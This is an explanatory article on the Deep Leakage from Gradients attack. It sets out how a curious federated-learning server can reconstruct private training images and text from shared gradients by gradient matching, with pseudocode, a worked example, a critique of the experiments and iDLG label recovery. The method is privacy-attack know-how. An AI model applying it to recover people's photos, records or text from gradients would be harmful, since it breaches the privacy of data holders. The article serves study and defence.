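# Deep Leakage from Gradients: Recovering Training Images by Gradient Matching

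## Why training systems share gradients, and what an attacker sees

Deep leakage from gradients (DLG) reconstructs private training data from gradients, the long lists of derivatives that computers exchange while they train a neural network together. The method is named after *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), by Zhu, Liu and Han of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In many joint training systems, photographs and medical records stay on the machines of the people or hospitals that hold them, and the machines share only gradients. DLG takes one of these gradients, starts with an image of random noise, and adjusts the image until it yields the same gradient on the same neural network. When the search works, the result is a close copy of the private image. Researchers call any reconstruction of training data from gradients *gradient inversion*.

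### One step of training

An image classifier is a function $F(x;W)$. Its input $x$ is an image, written as a list of pixel values, and its output is a score for each class the image might belong to. The weights $W$ are the function's adjustable numbers. Even a modest network has many weights. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) includes a handwritten-digit classifier with 1,663,370 weights for images of 28 by 28 pixels.

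Training changes the weights so that the outputs get closer to the correct labels. The loss $\ell(F(x;W),y)$ puts a single number on the error for an image $x$ with label $y$. The gradient is the derivative of that loss with respect to every weight, so it is a list exactly as long as $W$, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that one weight rose slightly. A training step moves every weight a little way against its derivative:

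$$\nabla W_t=\frac{\partial\,\ell(F(x;W_t),y)}{\partial W_t},\qquad W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\,\nabla W_t$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

A network with one weight, $F(x;w)=wx$, and the loss $(wx-y)^2$ shows the problem. The derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ is $2x(wx-y)$, which contains the private values $x$ and $y$. With $w=1$, $x=3$ and $y=5$, the loss is 4 and the gradient is −12. A learning rate of 0.01 moves $w$ to 1.12, and the loss drops to about 2.69. The gradient of −12 alone is not enough to recover $x$ and $y$, because many pairs produce it. But the digit classifier above produces 1.66 million gradient values from one picture of 784 pixels.

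Training code usually draws a batch, a small group of examples, and averages the loss over it. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a batch of 32 images yields one list of derivatives, each averaged over all 32 images.

### What leaves the client

Large networks train slowly on one machine, so engineers split the data across many machines, which exchange gradients. This arrangement also appeals to organizations that cannot or will not pool their data, such as hospitals with patient records. McMahan and colleagues at Google, who were thinking of phones, named the approach federated learning. A central server sends the current weights to a set of clients, each client computes an update on its own data, and the server combines the updates without receiving the photos or typed text.

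They described two versions. In *federated SGD* (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure above run on batches), client $k$ computes one gradient $g_k$ at the current weights and sends it. The server weights each gradient by the client's share $n_k/n$ of the examples and takes a single step:

$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,g_k$$

In the original formulation, the batch was all the data the client held. Research on attacks usually uses a smaller batch. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026), for example, the client returns the gradient of one local batch in a single round.

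In *federated averaging*, each client takes many steps locally, then sends its new weights to the server, which averages the clients' weights. A client with $n_k$ examples, batches of size $B$ and $E$ passes over its data takes $E\,n_k/B$ steps per round. For example, a client with 600 digit images, batches of 50 and 20 passes takes 240 steps. McMahan and colleagues wanted to save bandwidth, assuming uploads of 1 MB per second or less. They found that the extra local work cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

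The difference affects what an attacker can recover. If a client takes one step and sends its weights, the server can compute the exact gradient by subtracting the old weights and dividing by $-\eta$. After 240 steps, the same calculation gives the sum of 240 gradients, and the client computed all but the first at intermediate weights that the server never received.

In systems without a central server, each machine passes gradients to its neighbours, for instance around a ring, until all of them hold the average. Zhu and colleagues consider this worse for privacy because any participant can attack its neighbours, whereas a central server exposes the data only to whoever runs it. Their attack assumes that the neighbour receives one participant's gradient by itself; a running total over several machines is harder to attack.

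### What the attacker knows

The usual attacker in this literature is an honest-but-curious server, which follows the training protocol but tries to work out private data from what it receives. In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) allow the server to store and process each user's update separately, but not to change the network's architecture to suit the attack or send out fake weights. They add that the attack becomes nearly trivial without these restrictions.

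The attacker has the function $F$, the current weights $W_t$ and one client's gradient, called the shared gradient from here on. The server gets all of this without a break-in, because it needs the architecture and weights to run the training and the client sends it the gradient. The attacker doesn't have the data. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) also assumes the attacker has no prior knowledge of how the clients' data are distributed. Many attacks don't meet this stricter condition, since even a preference for smooth images relies on such knowledge. In a system without a server, a curious peer takes the server's place.

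*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) says that most deployed federated systems assume an honest-but-curious server. It treats servers that tamper with the model as a separate threat, partly because clients can detect the tampering. Researchers disagree about whether a curious server in a real deployment gets anything as clean as one client's single-batch gradient.

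### What was already known to leak

Researchers who had looked closely at gradients knew they could contain private information. McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. In a footnote, they acknowledged that for a simple model whose inputs are word counts, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words a user has typed. They wrote that dense networks for images are a harder target, "though attacks are still possible".

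*Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) used the leak of words through gradients to attack neural networks. A language model begins with an embedding layer, a table with one row of weights per vocabulary word. In a training step, only the rows for words in the batch get a nonzero gradient, so an eavesdropper can list the words in the batch. The eavesdropper can then test whether a particular review was in the training data by checking whether all its words appear. On health-related Yelp reviews, this test identified every review that was there. Its precision, the share of reviews it flagged that were actually there, was 0.92 with batches of 32 but fell to 0.62 with batches of 512, because a large batch contains so many words that most reviews seem to fit. The attack doesn't recover the order of the words, so the sentences stay hidden.

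Their other attack works on images and infers a property of the batch. The attacker collects pictures with and without some feature, such as sunglasses, runs both kinds through the current shared model, and trains an ordinary classifier to tell the resulting gradients apart. The attacker then runs the classifier on the victim's gradient. When the shared model was being trained to recognise gender from photographs of faces, the classifier identified the batches with sunglasses perfectly (an AUC of 1.0, where guessing scores 0.5), although sunglasses had almost no correlation with gender in the data. In a similar test, it could often detect that a particular person appeared in a batch when half the photos showed other people. Melis and colleagues traced this to the lower layers of the network, which separate images by many features that the task does not need. The attack breaches privacy, but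 it only gives a yes or no answer about a feature that the attacker has chosen in advance and has labelled examples of.

In *Deep Models Under the GAN*, Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017) used a generative adversarial network (GAN) to get pictures out of a shared model. A GAN has a generator that makes images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves against the other. The attacker takes part in the training and uses the shared model as the discriminator, so the generator learns to make images of a class that only the victim holds. The attacker also trains on the generated images with false labels, which makes the victim's model reveal more distinctive detail. This attacker therefore interferes with the training instead of only observing it. The resulting pictures are look-alikes. Hitaj and colleagues compare the process to a police artist drawing a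 face from a witness's description, and state that the generated face was not in the training set. Melis and colleagues point out that if a class consists of photos of one person, any image typical of the class will resemble the training photos. When they ran the attack on a gender classifier, it produced a generic female face, and nothing in the image showed whether any specific woman's photo had been used.

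Exact recovery was possible in a special case. Zhu and Blaschko (2020), in *R-GAP*, credit Phong and colleagues with a formula that computes the input of a fully connected layer directly from its gradients.

The closest ancestor of DLG is a component of a bigger machine. Wang, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives*, built a GAN attack for a server that wants the data of one chosen client. Their discriminator had to learn which client an image came from, and for that it needed samples from each client, which the server did not have. So they manufactured some. Starting from random noise $X_k$, they searched for images whose update $u^{X_k}$ matched the update $u^k$ that client $k$ had really sent:

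$$\min_{X_k}\ \lVert u^k-u^{X_k}\rVert_2+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{TV}(X_k)$$

The second term is total variation, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels that discourages speckled results. The optimiser was L-BFGS, which estimates curvature from recent steps and which DLG later used too. This is gradient matching with an image penalty that the 2019 paper did not use. In the passive version of the attack, the server only analyses the updates it receives, so the attack fits the honest-but-curious model.

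Wang and colleagues used the matched images only as input to the discriminator and presented the generator's output as the result, for example rotated digits from the only one of ten clients whose digits were rotated. Zhu and Blaschko credit them with the idea but say they did not realise that the matching step could do better alone, and credit DLG as the first method to rely on it entirely. That seems right. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* does not cite the earlier paper, and it is too generous in describing DLG as the first algorithm to obtain private training data from shared gradients. It calls the earlier leaks "shallow", hence the "deep" in its title.

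### How close is a copy?

To judge a reconstruction $\hat{x}$, researchers compare it with the original $x$, which they have and a real attacker does not. Mean squared error averages the squared difference over all $N$ pixel values (for a colour image, height times width times three):

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

Peak signal-to-noise ratio puts the same error on a decibel scale, where higher is better and MAX is the largest value a pixel can take:

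$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

With pixels between 0 and 1, an MSE of 0.0001 gives a PSNR of $10\log_{10}(1/0.0001)=40$ dB. Every tenfold cut in MSE adds 10 dB. An MSE can't be interpreted without the pixel scale, because the same image pair has an MSE of about 6.5 if pixels run from 0 to 255, though its PSNR is still 40 dB.

Both numbers treat pixels one by one, so shifting a picture sideways by a single pixel can ruin its score while leaving it perfectly recognisable. The structural similarity index (SSIM), from Wang, Bovik and colleagues' *Image Quality Assessment* (2004), compares brightness, contrast and pattern:

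$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\hat{x}}+C_1)(2\sigma_{x\hat{x}}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{\hat{x}}^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{\hat{x}}^2+C_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is a mean, $\sigma^2$ is a variance and $\sigma_{x\hat{x}}$ is the covariance of the two images. The constants $C_1=(0.01\,\mathrm{MAX})^2$ and $C_2=(0.03\,\mathrm{MAX})^2$ keep the fraction stable when the other terms are small. Software normally computes the score in a small sliding window and averages the results. The score is 1 only for identical images.

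In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity*, Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared a dozen public implementations of SSIM and called it a "bendable ruler" because they differed so much in windows, scaling and treatment of borders. The papers on gradient attacks do not set a standard version. *SAPAG* (2020) gives the formula without a window, and *TIP* (2026) applies it to each colour channel and averages the three results. Small differences in SSIM between papers are therefore best ignored.

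None of these scores measures privacy directly. In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (2023), human annotators judged whether they could recognise reconstructions made by four attacks on five datasets. PSNR and SSIM correlated only weakly with their answers, and the two metrics often contradicted each other.

Zhu and colleagues describe their recovered images as "pixel-wise accurate", a claim that can be measured. Ordinary image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so a recovered value rounds to the right level only if it is within half a level of the original, or about 0.002 on the 0-to-1 scale. If every value is that close, the MSE is below 0.000004 and the PSNR is above 54 dB, though an image could meet both thresholds and still have a few wrong pixels. A 40 dB copy is off by two or three levels on a typical pixel, which hardly anyone would notice. *Perfect Gradient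 Inversion in Federated Learning* (2024) sets the strictest standard with a different kind of attack, reporting an MSE of 0 and an SSIM of 1 on batches of ten.

The DLG paper reports an MSE below 0.03 on each of four image datasets, compared with more than 0.2 for the earlier GAN approach. An MSE of 0.03 corresponds to a PSNR of only 15 dB, or a typical error of about 44 levels out of 255. Because 0.03 is an upper bound, many individual images may have come out far better, but the number alone does not establish pixel accuracy.

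## The DLG algorithm step by step, and what it first recovered

A gradient looks nothing like the image that produced it, but an attacker can easily check a guess at the image by running it through the same network and measuring how far the resulting gradient is from the one the client sent. DLG searches for the image by repeatedly adjusting the guess to reduce this distance.

### The objective

Zhu and colleagues call the guess a dummy input $x'$ and a dummy label $y'$. Together they yield a dummy gradient on the same network with the same weights:

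$$\nabla W'=\frac{\partial\,\ell(F(x';W),y')}{\partial W}$$

The attacker looks for the pair that brings the dummy gradient as close as possible to the shared gradient $\nabla W$. The measure of closeness is the squared Euclidean distance, called the gradient distance from here on:

$$x'^*,y'^*=\arg\min_{x',y'}D(x',y'),\qquad D(x',y')=\lVert\nabla W'-\nabla W\rVert^2=\sum_k\,(g'_k-g_k)^2$$

Here $g'_k$ and $g_k$ are the entries of the two gradients for weight $k$. The attacker subtracts one gradient from the other, squares each difference and adds up the squares. Zhu and colleagues included every trainable weight in the sum.

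The private example has a gradient distance of exactly zero, so it is always a global minimum of $D$. The attack works if the search reaches it rather than another pair with an equally low score. Wang and colleagues had added a total-variation penalty to discourage speckle, but DLG has no term that favours images that look like photographs, so a dummy made of pure static would score just as well if its gradient matched.

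Later attacks kept this basic scheme but changed the distance measure, the optimiser and the starting point. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, still treat gradient matching as the core of such attacks.

### The algorithm line by line

The procedure is short. In pseudocode, for a single private image:

```
DLG(F, W, shared_gradient):
    x' ← random numbers from N(0,1), in the shape of the input
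    y' ← random numbers from N(0,1), one for each class
    repeat n times:
        dummy_gradient ← ∂ loss(F(x'; W), softmax(y')) / ∂W
        D ← sum of (dummy_gradient − shared_gradient)²
        update x' and y' together:
            x' ← x' − η · ∂D/∂x'
            y' ← y' − η · ∂D/∂y'
    return x', softmax(y')
```

The attacker starts by drawing every pixel value of the dummy input from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For a 32 by 32 colour image, this is 3,072 numbers. Half of them are negative and about one in six is greater than 1, so roughly two-thirds lie outside the 0-to-1 range of a real image. Nothing in the algorithm forces these values back into range, so they return to it only if matching the shared gradient moves them there.

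**The dummy label.** A class label such as "37" is a poor thing to search over. An optimiser can't nudge it a little towards 38, and class 38 would be no closer to the truth anyway. So the attacker keeps one ordinary number per class and passes the list through the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$q_c=\frac{e^{y'_c}}{\sum_j e^{y'_j}}$$

With three classes and starting values of 0.2, −1.0 and 1.5, softmax gives shares $q_c$ of about 0.20, 0.06 and 0.74. This guess favors the third class, and small changes to the three values change the shares smoothly. The loss compares the shares with the network's predicted probabilities $p_c$. The usual classification loss is cross-entropy, $\ell=-\sum_c q_c\log p_c$. The true label has a share of 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, which softmax can approximate as closely as the attacker likes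 but never match exactly.

In the formal algorithm, Zhu and colleagues put $y'$ directly into the loss. They describe the softmax only with the image experiments, but they also use it in their released code. Later researchers found that an attacker can often read the label from the gradient instead of searching for it.

**The dummy gradient and the distance.** The attacker runs the dummy image through the network, computes the loss against the dummy label, and takes the derivative with respect to every weight. The client did the same calculation on the private image. The attacker then computes $D$, the distance between the dummy gradient and the client's gradient. The attacker can track progress only through $D$, because measures such as MSE and PSNR need the original image.

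**The update.** In ordinary training, the data stay fixed and the weights move. Here the attacker holds the weights still and moves the data. Zhu and colleagues write the step as plain gradient descent, with a step size $\eta$ for both the input and the label:

$$x'_{i+1}=x'_i-\eta\,\nabla_{x'_i}D_i,\qquad y'_{i+1}=y'_i-\eta\,\nabla_{y'_i}D_i$$

The weights must stay fixed because the client computed the shared gradient at those values. At different weights, even the real image would produce a different gradient, so the shared gradient would be the wrong target for the search.

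After $n$ rounds, the attacker keeps the last dummy input and label as the reconstruction. For a batch of several images, Zhu and colleagues changed the algorithm to update only one dummy image at each step.

### Why the update needs second derivatives

The update requires the slope of $D$ with respect to each pixel. The shared gradient is a fixed list of numbers, so only the dummy gradient changes when a pixel changes. Applying the chain rule to each squared difference gives, for pixel $j$:

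$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial x'_j}=2\sum_k\,(g'_k-g_k)\,\frac{\partial g'_k}{\partial x'_j}$$

But $g'_k$ is already a derivative: it is the slope of the loss with respect to weight $k$. Its own derivative with respect to a pixel is therefore a second derivative, taken once by a weight and once by a pixel:

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial x'_j}=2\sum_k\,(g'_k-g_k)\,\frac{\partial^2 \ell(F(x';W),y')}{\partial x'_j\,\partial W_k}$$

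The first factor in each term is the current mismatch at weight $k$. The second is the rate at which that entry of the dummy gradient changes as pixel $j$ gets brighter. A pixel gets a large update when it strongly affects entries that are badly wrong. The formula for the label replaces $x'_j$ with $y'_c$ and applies the chain rule once more for the softmax.

The attacker doesn't have to write out all these second derivatives, which for the digit classifier of McMahan and colleagues would fill a table with 1.3 billion entries, one for every pair of a weight and a pixel. Treating the mismatch $v=2(\nabla W'-\nabla W)$ as a constant and differentiating the single number $v\cdot\nabla W'$ with respect to the image gives the same sum. This means running backpropagation, the standard method for computing derivatives in a network, a second time through the calculation of the first. PyTorch, the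 library that Zhu and colleagues used, normally discards its record of a gradient calculation once the gradient is computed. The released code sets `create_graph` to keep the record, so that the library can differentiate through it. A search step then takes a few times as much computation as a training step, and the whole attack fits in fewer than 20 lines of code.

DLG requires the network to be twice differentiable. Zhu and colleagues call this a mild assumption and say that most modern networks satisfy it. That is generous, because the most common activation function in image networks at the time was the ReLU, which isn't differentiable at zero. It passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so its slope is 1 on one side of zero and 0 on the other. When a change to a pixel moves a unit's input across zero, the gradient entries that depend on that slope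 jump, and so does $D$, by an amount that can't be predicted from the local slope of $D$.

### One step by hand

A very small model is enough to show every part of the calculation. Its output is $w\cdot x+b$, where $b$ is a bias, a weight that isn't multiplied by any input. The loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac12 r^2$, where $r=w\cdot x+b-y$ and $y$ is the target. The weights are $w=(1,2)$ and $b=0$, and the private example is $x=(0.5,\,0.2)$ with $y=0$.

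The client's output is $1\times0.5+2\times0.2+0=0.9$, so the error $r$ is also 0.9. The derivative of the loss is $r\,x$ for the two weights and $r$ for the bias:

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial w}=0.9\times(0.5,\,0.2)=(0.45,\,0.18),\qquad\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial b}=0.9$$

These three numbers are the shared gradient.

Suppose the attacker starts from $x'=(0,0)$ and $y'=-1$. (DLG would draw these at random, but round numbers are easier to follow, and a numerical target needs no softmax.) The dummy output is 0 and the dummy error is $r'=0-(-1)=1$. The dummy gradient is then $(0,0)$ for the weights and 1 for the bias, and the gradient distance is:

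$$D=(0-0.45)^2+(0-0.18)^2+(1-0.9)^2=0.2025+0.0324+0.0100=0.2449$$

Now the attacker needs the second derivatives. The three entries of the dummy gradient are $r'x'_1$, $r'x'_2$ and $r'$, where $r'=x'_1+2x'_2-y'$. At the starting point:

- raising $x'_1$ changes the three entries at rates of 1, 0 and 1;
- raising $x'_2$ changes them at rates of 0, 1 and 2;
- raising $y'$ changes them at rates of 0, 0 and −1.

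Multiplying these rates by the mismatches of −0.45, −0.18 and 0.1, adding up and doubling gives the three slopes:

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial x'_1}=2\,(-0.45+0.1)=-0.70$$

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial x'_2}=2\,(-0.18+0.1\times2)=0.04$$

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial y'}=2\,(0.1\times(-1))=-0.20$$

With a step size of 0.1, the attacker moves each value against its slope. The input becomes $(0.07,\,-0.004)$ and the target becomes $-0.98$. The new output is $0.07-0.008=0.062$, so the new error is $0.062+0.98=1.042$. The new gradient follows from that, and the distance with it:

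$$D=(0.0729-0.45)^2+(-0.0042-0.18)^2+(1.042-0.9)^2\approx0.1422+0.0339+0.0202=0.1963$$

| | Private example | Start | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (0.5, 0.2) | (0, 0) | (0.07, −0.004) |
| Target | 0 | −1 | −0.98 |
| Error | 0.9 | 1 | 1.042 |
| Gradient for the weights | (0.45, 0.18) | (0, 0) | (0.0729, −0.0042) |
| Gradient for the bias | 0.9 | 1 | 1.042 |
| Gradient distance | 0 | 0.2449 | 0.1963 |

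The distance fell by a fifth, but the second input moved away from its true value of 0.2, and the mismatch at the bias grew. Raising the second input would have improved the match in the second gradient entry, but it would also have raised the error, which was already too high. With a weight of 2, the effect on the error was slightly stronger. A short enough descent step is guaranteed to reduce only the total distance. A second step of the same size lowers it to about 0.163.

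Only the private example gives a distance of zero. Matching the bias entry requires $r'=0.9$. The weight entries then require the input to be $(0.45,\,0.18)/0.9=(0.5,\,0.2)$, and the target has to be 0. The search also cannot get stuck anywhere else from this start. Any other point where all three slopes vanish must have $r'=0$, which makes the distance $0.45^2+0.18^2+0.9^2=1.0449$, far above where the attacker began. Without the bias, the attacker would have two equations for three unknowns, the same shortage that made the one-weight example in the previous section unsolvable.

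The search is slow, however, because near the private example $D$ curves more than 100 times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its flattest. A fixed step has to be short enough for the steep direction, or the search bounces from side to side. The limit here is just under 0.099, so even the step of 0.1 would eventually be too long. With a safe step of 0.05, the attacker needs hundreds of steps to cover the remaining distance along the flat direction, even though the problem has only three unknowns.

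### The optimiser and its settings

For this reason Zhu and colleagues didn't use plain gradient descent in their experiments, although their statement of the algorithm has it. They used L-BFGS. This optimiser keeps a record of its recent moves and of how the slope changed after each one. From that record it estimates how sharply $D$ curves in each direction, then takes long steps where $D$ is flat and short ones where it is steep. If $z$ is the dummy input and label joined into one list, the update is:

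$$z_{i+1}=z_i-\eta\,H_i\,\nabla D(z_i)$$

$H_i$ is the estimate of the inverse curvature. With a single unknown, it would be one divided by the curvature, and a step with $\eta=1$ would then land exactly at the bottom of a parabola.

Zhu and colleagues set the learning rate $\eta$ to 1 and the history size to 100, so L-BFGS estimates the curvature of $D$ from the last 100 steps. A CIFAR-100 image and its label have 3,172 unknowns, so a full matrix of second derivatives would have about 10 million entries. Storing 100 steps and the corresponding changes in gradient takes about 634,000. L-BFGS also avoids computing the third derivatives of the loss that the exact curvature of $D$ depends on, because it only compares successive gradients of $D$.

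Zhu and colleagues ran the attack for 1,200 iterations on images and 100 on text, with "max iterations 20" as a further setting. One NeurIPS reviewer found the meaning of "iteration" unclear. The most natural reading comes from PyTorch, where each call to L-BFGS makes up to 20 internal updates by default. The loop in the released code makes 300 calls, and the horizontal axis of the plots in the published paper runs to 1,200. If an iteration is one call, an attack on an image could take up to 24,000 updates in the paper and 6,000 in the released code. Either number is hard to reconcile with the introduction's claim of full recovery "in just a few gradient steps".

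L-BFGS is fast when its estimate of the curvature is good but can fail badly when it isn't. PyTorch's default version takes the step the estimate suggests without checking whether $D$ went down. On a public code page of first author Ligeng Zhu (GitHub account Lyken17), a user posted the log of a failed run. The loss fell from 117.4 at the start to 0.0004 at iteration 80, but by iteration 90 it had jumped to 213.9, and it stayed at exactly that value until the log ended at iteration 290. Zhu replied that L-BFGS was probably to blame and that he was testing Adam, an optimiser that uses only first derivatives of the function it minimises, as a more robust choice. Another user fixed the problem by removing the line that set the random seed, which suggests that the starting point mattered too.

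An attacker could limit the damage from such a blow-up by saving the dummy with the lowest distance so far. DLG as published returns the last dummy, which would have been useless in this run, even though the search was almost certainly close to the answer at iteration 80.

A user commenting on the same page also noticed that the first public code made the attack easier by fixing the label at its true value, whereas the paper treats the label as unknown.

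### What the attack recovered from images

Zhu and colleagues tested DLG on four image datasets: MNIST (small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs), CIFAR-100 (32-by-32-pixel colour photographs of 100 kinds of object), and Labeled Faces in the Wild, or LFW (photographs of faces). The network was ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier of a widely used type.

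Zhu and colleagues changed the network in two ways. They replaced every ReLU with a sigmoid, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, a smooth S-shaped curve with derivatives of every order. They also removed the strides. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image, and a stride of 2 makes it skip every other position. They justify both changes by saying the model must be twice differentiable. That explains the sigmoid but not the strides, since skipping positions doesn't make a layer less smooth. Removing the strides more likely helped because the layers then keep the full resolution of the image, so fine detail has more influence on the gradient.

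These changes limit what the experiment can prove. An honest-but-curious server attacks whatever network the clients are training, and in 2019 few engineers would have trained a ResNet with sigmoids and no strides. The results establish that a gradient from a deep convolutional network can reveal an image, which was new, but not that gradients from the standard ResNet do. One user on the code page reported making both changes and still failing to recover anything from a ResNet. How much success depends on the network and its weights is a large, separate question.

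All the weights were random. Zhu and colleagues present this as the more general case and say the attack can happen at any time during training, because it doesn't require the network to have converged. Using untrained networks also rules out the possibility that the reconstructions relied on information about faces learned in training, as they might with a trained face classifier and as they do in the GAN attacks. However, experiments on random weights test the attack only at the very start of training, so they aren't evidence that it works after many rounds.

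Zhu and colleagues show one image from each dataset at the start and after 10, 50, 100 and 500 iterations, next to the original. Each begins as coloured static and ends as what they describe as almost identical to the original, apart from a few stray pixels. The digit on its plain background was the easiest to recover, and the face took more iterations. In a separate test with the smaller ResNet-20, a single CIFAR image needed 270 iterations.

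"Deep Leakage from Gradients" compares these pictures with the output of a GAN attack like that of Hitaj and colleagues, although it credits the attack to Melis and colleagues. The GAN attacker knew the class label, which DLG has to recover. The GAN did well only on MNIST. On SVHN it produced a readable 9 that was not the 9 in the private image. The face was worse, and the CIFAR image was unrecognisable.

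The previous section gave errors below 0.03 for DLG and above 0.2 for the GAN. A plain mid-grey rectangle would have a mean squared error of at most 0.25, whatever the original image, because no pixel value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. The GAN's error is therefore close to the worst a grey rectangle could get. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the GAN, though, because it is trained to produce a typical member of a class, and a convincing 9 in different handwriting scores very badly pixel by pixel. The recovered images are better evidence for DLG than the average errors, because a search that returns the same face in the same pose against the same background has clearly found the training example and not a look-alike.

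Zhu and colleagues also plotted the gradient distance and the image error over the course of a search, and the two fell together. This is the most useful plot for an attacker, who can see only the gradient distance but wants to know the image error. However, a small distance may not always mean a good copy, because other images might produce nearly the same gradient. The plot comes from a successful search, which doesn't rule out that possibility.

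The same plot shows the distance for each layer. One reviewer noticed that the layers nearest the output seemed to have the smallest mismatches, and asked why the attacker shouldn't match only those layers and what the images would look like then. Zhu and colleagues matched all the layers and did not report a test with only those layers.

### What it recovered from text

Words pose an extra problem because an optimiser can't adjust a word a little at a time. Zhu and colleagues tested DLG on BERT, a language model that learns by predicting words hidden from a sentence, in this case 15% of them. BERT's embedding layer turns each word or piece of a word into a row of numbers, its embedding. The attacker searches over dummy embeddings in the same way as over pixels, then replaces each one with the word whose entry in the embedding table is nearest. The three test sentences came from the NeurIPS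 conference website. The reconstructions started as gibberish and were still mostly gibberish after 10 iterations. After 20, "annual conference" had appeared in the third, and after 30 all three were almost complete. Most of the remaining errors came from the tokeniser, which had removed the capitals and split "tutorials" in two. DLG reveals much more than the leak that Melis and colleagues had used, since the attacker gets the words in order. But three sentences with no overall score are weak evidence, and the random weights may have helped. If the embedding table was random too, its entries lay far apart, so a rough match would have been enough to identify the right word.

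### What the reviewers asked

The NeurIPS reviewers of "Deep Leakage from Gradients" were impressed by the idea but frustrated by how little the paper reported about the experiments. One asked which CIFAR dataset Zhu and colleagues had used, whether they had matched the gradients for all the weights, and whether the network had been trained. According to the published version, they used CIFAR-100 and matched the gradients for every weight in an untrained network.

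Zhu and colleagues don't say how they chose the images in their figures or what a random sample would look like, though the same reviewer asked about both. They write that they measured the error "on all dataset images", but CIFAR-100 alone has 60,000, which would have taken a single machine about six weeks at even one minute per image. They don't report the number of runs, the spread around the averages or the number of failures, so a reader can't tell whether DLG nearly always works on this network or only on well-chosen examples. The log on the code page shows that at least some runs collapsed.

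Another reviewer expected L-BFGS to be slow and pointed out that the paper gave no running time. The published version doesn't give one either. An hour of computing would hardly matter to a server operator who wants one particular patient's scan, but for one who wants to read every update from thousands of phones, the running time determines whether the attack is practical. A third reviewer asked for a fuller discussion of the switch from ReLU to sigmoid, and of which other networks an attacker would have to alter. The published paper has a single sentence about the two changes to the network.

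In the most serious objection, one reviewer called the setting contrived because clients in federated learning usually run federated averaging, while DLG needs the gradient of one small batch. The reviewer conceded that machines in a computing cluster do exchange such gradients at every step, but said that an attacker there may well have access to the raw data already. The reviewer who summed up the discussion had a similar doubt about batched gradients and called Zhu and colleagues' paper borderline. That reviewer still leaned towards acceptance, because large companies might be using federated learning in the belief that it protected privacy, and evidence against this could change what they did.

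## Reading the label directly from the gradient

DLG searches for the image and label together, and often gets the label wrong. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG* ("improved DLG"), counted these failures and showed how to avoid them when the gradient comes from a single example with an ordinary class label. The attacker can read the label from the last layer's gradient before searching for the image.

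### How the search ends on a wrong label

The softmax that produces the dummy label is probably part of the reason DLG picks wrong labels, though Zhao and colleagues don't explain these errors. Each class probability $q_c$ changes with its logit at a rate of $q_c(1-q_c)$, which is 0.25 when the probability is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when it is 0.99. In the early steps the dummy image is mostly noise, so the label that fits it best may well be wrong. If the optimiser gives that class nearly all the probability, the label almost stops changing, and the optimiser keeps fitting the image to it.

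### The minus sign

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a score $z_i$, and a softmax turns the scores into predicted probabilities $p_i$. A hard, or one-hot, label has a 1 for the true class $c$ and a 0 for every other class, so only one term of the cross-entropy loss remains:

$$\ell=-\log p_c=-z_c+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to $z_i$ is $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_i$. The term $-z_c$ contributes −1, but only for the true class:

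$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial z_i}=\begin{cases}p_i-1 & \text{if } i=c\\ p_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so this derivative is negative for the true class and positive for all the others. With probabilities of (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and true class 2, the derivatives are (0.2, −0.5, 0.3). If the true class were 1, they would be (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3), even though class 2 still has the highest probability.

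The client sends derivatives for the weights, not for the scores. But the last layer computes each score as $z_i=w_i\cdot a+b_i$, where $a$ is the list of activations from the layer before. Writing $y_i$ for the label's entry for class $i$, the chain rule gives:

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial w_i}=(p_i-y_i)\,a,\qquad \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial b_i}=p_i-y_i$$

If the layer has biases, their gradient is the list (0.2, −0.5, 0.3). Zhao and colleagues use the weight gradients instead, so their rule also works without biases. If the activations are $a=(1,\,0.4)$, the weight gradients for the three classes are (0.2, 0.08), (−0.5, −0.2) and (0.3, 0.12), and only the true class has negative entries. The rule works whenever the activations can't be negative, as with ReLU and sigmoid.

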